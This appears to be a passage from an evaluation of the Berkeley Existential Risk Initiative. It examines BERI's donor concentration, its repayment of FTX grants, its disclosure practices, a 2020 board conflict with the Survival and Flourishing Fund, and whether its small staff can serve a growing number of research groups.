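Bernath's July 2022 figures on the EA Forum add up to about $17 million. Most are rounded minimums, so the shares below are approximate. The last column leaves out the $5 million that Tallinn gave in December 2017 for BERI to pass on to other organisations.

| Source | Given by July 2022 | Share of total | Share without the 2017 gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $7.0m | 41% | 17% |
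| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6m | 9% | 13% |
| Open Philanthropy | $3.3m | 19% | 28% |
| Future Fund | $0.1m | 1% | 1% |
| Others | $5.0m | 29% | 42% |

The money listed under the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) probably all came from Tallinn too. By that date he had paid for $1,616,000 of the grants that SFF recommended to BERI, which closely matches Bernath's "more than $1.6 million". If so, Tallinn had supplied about half of BERI's money, and he and Open Philanthropy together had supplied about 70%.

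For the university program, 70% is too high. Excluding the 2017 gift, the same sources provided about 58%. Much of the rest was earmarked for particular groups, and losing an earmarked grant mainly hurts the group it funds. If a donor stopped paying for engineers at CHAI, CHAI would lose its engineers, but BERI could still pay a contractor to work for a professor at Princeton.

BERI's own staff depend on general support, though, and its sources are more concentrated. SFF and Open Philanthropy have given BERI $1.23 million in recorded general support since 2020. Tallinn paid $654,000 of it, Moskovitz paid $328,000, and Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave the other $250,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported BERI in 2021, was due to receive $2.1 million from Tallinn that year on SFF's recommendation. BERI's unnamed donors may also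 have given general support, but nearly all the money with a known source comes from Tallinn or from Moskovitz and Tuna.

The 2026 SFF round did little to change this. Moskovitz paid for about $2.1 million of the $3.0 million in grants to BERI and its projects, so Tallinn's share fell. But Moskovitz was already the source of much of BERI's funding.

In BERI's defence, it kept operating through three years without general support from SFF. Its revenue from services in 2024, probably mostly fees from hosted projects, was more than five times SFF's general support that year, so BERI seems able to pay its staff without asking donors for general support. However, the projects often get their own money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, so either donor could still reduce BERI's income by cutting grants to those projects.

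### The FTX money

One BERI donor, the Future Fund, has already collapsed along with FTX, the exchange behind it. The fund gave BERI a $100,000 grant. In 2022 it also awarded $155,000, which BERI administered, for MineRL BASALT, a competition at a machine learning conference. Contestants build AI systems that learn from human feedback in the video game Minecraft. Open Philanthropy separately gave BERI $70,000 for the competition.

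FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's staff resigned the same day. A jury later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of defrauding its customers. Some researchers at leading universities never received the money the fund had promised them, while others tried to repay grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023).

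Bernath publicly asked whether charities should return FTX money even if the law let them keep it. He wanted people to discuss this before the facts were clear, because grantees would be tempted to find reasons to keep their grants. He thought he would return BERI's FTX money if it turned out to have come from immoral conduct, even if that meant cancelling projects. But he did not know how to decide whether the money came from honest or dishonest profits.

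The replies were divided. Some people argued that innocent grantees could do far more good with the money than FTX's customers would, and that the grants were tiny next to losses of perhaps $10 billion or more. Another commenter compared a grantee who kept the money to someone who keeps a car after learning that the friend who gave it to them had stolen it, but applied this only to money not yet spent or committed.

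In February 2024 BERI announced that it had reached a settlement and returned all its FTX funds. It posted the news on the EA Forum partly to help other grantees who might face clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's estate demands back money the company gave away. The only commenter called the decision good both ethically and strategically.

BERI probably returned $389,745 of FTX money, the amount of returned grant money listed in its 2023 tax return. This is about $135,000 more than the two known Future Fund grants combined, so BERI may have held other FTX money, or the figure may include a refund to a different donor.

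Other charities handled their FTX money differently. GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health, had received $1.5 million of it through an intermediary. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, less legal and administrative costs, and GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it would set aside its $1.25 million and return it. It had spent little of the money and had other donors willing to fill the gap.

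The repayment could have hurt BERI badly, because it equalled more than half of the roughly $720,000 that BERI could spend freely at the end of 2022. Yet BERI still had about $700,000 in free reserves a year later, so it either replaced the money or had kept much of it unspent. BERI survived the loss of a small donor, but the loss of Tallinn or Open Philanthropy would be much harder to survive.

### What BERI discloses

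BERI is more open about its finances than a charity of its size has to be. Its transparency page includes tax filings, audited accounts, annual reports, its founding application to the tax authorities, and bylaws with a conflict-of-interest policy. The missing 2018 audit and the lighter review for 2019 look less suspicious because California requires audits only of charities with at least $2 million in annual revenue, and BERI's revenue was below that in both years.

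Some of the material is late. When BERI updated its donor list in July 2025, the page had annual reports and audits only up to 2023. BERI had published its goals for 2024 that January, so a report on how the year had gone was due by mid-2025. Donors had the financial results for 2024 but no annual account of what BERI had done with the money.

BERI names donors only with their permission. US law does not generally require public charities to publish their donors' names, and some people have good reasons for privacy. BERI's list is also more useful than a list of legal donors, because it can include the person who controls a foundation or advises a donor-advised fund. Tax records might show only the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. But while some large donors remain anonymous, outsiders cannot fully check whether BERI depends on a few people.

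BERI ended its 2020 and 2021 annual reports with predictions for the following year. For 2024, BERI (2024) added a list of goals, partly to make itself more accountable. This is a good practice, but it only works if BERI later reports how its predictions and goals turned out, and it appears not to have done so publicly for 2024. The budget that BERI gave Larks for 2022 is easier to check. BERI spent about 70% more than planned, though new earmarked grants account for much of the difference.

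On different parts of its 2026 home page, BERI said it had supported over 105, over 115 and more than 150 groups and projects. Some of these figures are probably out of date. Cooper used the middle figure for *active* collaborations, which should be smaller than the total since 2017. A donor could therefore calculate quite different costs per group from BERI's own figures.

BERI also has to be accountable to its employees, many of whom work in distant research groups. Anyone can report harassment to the executive director by email, or anonymously to a professional mediator who is not on BERI's staff. The mediator matters because BERI has so few managers, and a complaint may well be about one of them.

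Outside scrutiny of BERI is harder to find than documents. Larks credited Linch, another writer on the EA Forum, with the point that Open Philanthropy's dominance makes independent evaluation hard. Anyone who knows enough to judge BERI probably works in the same field and may hope for a grant or a job from Open Philanthropy. Tallinn's money raises a similar problem. Favourable opinions of BERI may still be right, but several may be less independent than they look.

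### BERI's board and its funder

BERI had a clear conflict of interest with SFF in the fund's early days. In 2020, BERI's board members were also advising SFF. That year, SFF recommended $247,000 in general support for BERI, its largest such grant to BERI until 2026.

The timing looks bad, but it does not prove favouritism. Tallinn paid for the grant himself and already knew BERI well, so he might have made it without any advice. BERI had also just lost its regranting role and was building up the university program. By 2021 SFF had a separate team, which recommended no general support for BERI that year or the next. One would expect this if the board members had been helping BERI, but BERI may not have applied for any. The new team recommended $1.6 million for BERI's collaborations in 2021, so it had evidently not turned against BERI.

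BERI's conflict-of-interest policy could solve only part of the problem. BERI can stop its directors from voting on its own decisions when they have a personal stake, but not from recommending BERI while they advise another fund. SFF would need its own rule that advisers stay out of discussions about charities they help govern. A list of who assessed BERI in 2020, and who stepped aside, would resolve most of the criticism. The 2021 separation was the right remedy for later rounds.

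### Can two people help everyone?

BERI had 14 university collaborations in January 2022, when Bernath was its only full-time core employee. Two years later it had 37 groups and two full-time core employees, or about 18 groups per employee instead of 14. BERI had also taken on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year, and new groups probably need the most attention.

Cooper's time records allow a rough estimate of the work per group. If both employees worked 40 hours a week and, like her, spent 35% of them on direct support:

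2 × 40 × 0.35 = 28 hours a week, or about 45 minutes for each of 37 groups

At that rate, 115 groups would need about 87 hours a week. That is more than two people's full-time work, not counting accounting, fundraising or management. To give every group the same attention as in January 2024 and still do the other work, BERI would need a core staff of about six. BERI describes its current team only as "small" and "fully remote".

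The estimate is crude because groups take very different amounts of time. A lab that needs one software subscription a month takes almost none, while a training program with dozens of visiting scholars may take hundreds of hours. The 115 also include sponsored projects, some of which have their own staff for daily administration.

Some costs should fall as BERI grows. Once it has learned how to pay one contractor in Germany, paying the next is easier, and one payroll system and one annual audit can serve many groups. But BERI now works in 15 countries, and each new country has its own employment and tax rules. Check-in calls and hiring rounds also don't get much quicker with practice. The cost per group will probably fall at first and then level off, while the total cost keeps rising.

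University groups pay BERI nothing for the basic service, so each new group adds to BERI's costs without adding to its income. BERI can cover those costs with general support or with fees from hosted projects. Otherwise it must limit the number of groups or let them wait longer.

Delays would damage the service most, because users value BERI largely for its speed, and a slow BERI would have few advantages over a university. BERI was serving only 14 groups at the time of the 2022 survey, so donors cannot tell from the results whether users are still as happy. An easy check would be for BERI to publish how long it takes to answer a request or sign a contract, and whether those times have grown.

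The $549,000 in general support from SFF in 2026 should help. It is more than BERI spent on management and fundraising in all of 2024, though it also has to cover staff time spent on the groups. Hiring permanent staff on the basis of one good year is risky, particularly when BERI received so much less in earlier rounds. BERI can grow without more general support if hosted projects pay enough, but it may then prioritize those projects over professors who use it for free.

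The most successful projects tend to leave BERI. The Centre for the Governance of AI received money through BERI in 2021 and later became a separate charity, as MATS did. This is good for the projects, but BERI loses any fees they were paying and has to replace them with new projects.

### Copies and alternatives

If BERI cannot serve everyone, other organisations could offer the same help. In 2022, Bernath asked whether animal welfare or global poverty needed an organisation like BERI. He suggested that such organisations might already exist, in which case a new one would only get in their way.

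Wildeford doubted that there would be enough demand for a copy of BERI. He thought that university research connected with effective altruism, except for work on the long-term future, usually meant one or two professors in a department, without the organisation or authority to take on large contracts. He could not think of an equivalent to the Future of Humanity Institute in other fields. Bernath answered that BERI also helped individual professors, with some success, so a copy would not need large institutes as clients.

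Aaron Gertler suggested asking J-PAL, a research network based at MIT that tests anti-poverty programs. J-PAL works with hundreds of development researchers and provides some support itself, though he guessed that it did not do many of the things BERI does. Bernath liked the idea but had no contact there. Nobody in the discussion made a plan to copy BERI or named an existing organisation that offered its full service in another field.

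Some organizations in the existential risk field are more similar to BERI. The Future of Humanity Foundation provided infrastructure and support for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, much as BERI did. Several charities also host projects for a wider range of groups. In its 2026 round, SFF directed grants for AI Safety Camp and four other projects to one of these charities, Ashgro, and grants for six projects besides BERI itself to BERI. New research projects can therefore choose among hosts, and BERI's hosting work would be fairly easy to replace.

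Universities can also take donations directly, and in 2026 SFF recommended grants to Cornell, Stanford and Berkeley themselves. In 2023 SFF recommended $380,000 for the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, payable to the university. In 2026 it recommended another $329,000, payable to BERI, even though the laboratory could already receive money through the university. One case can't prove that BERI is better, and the laboratory may have switched for reasons unrelated to speed.
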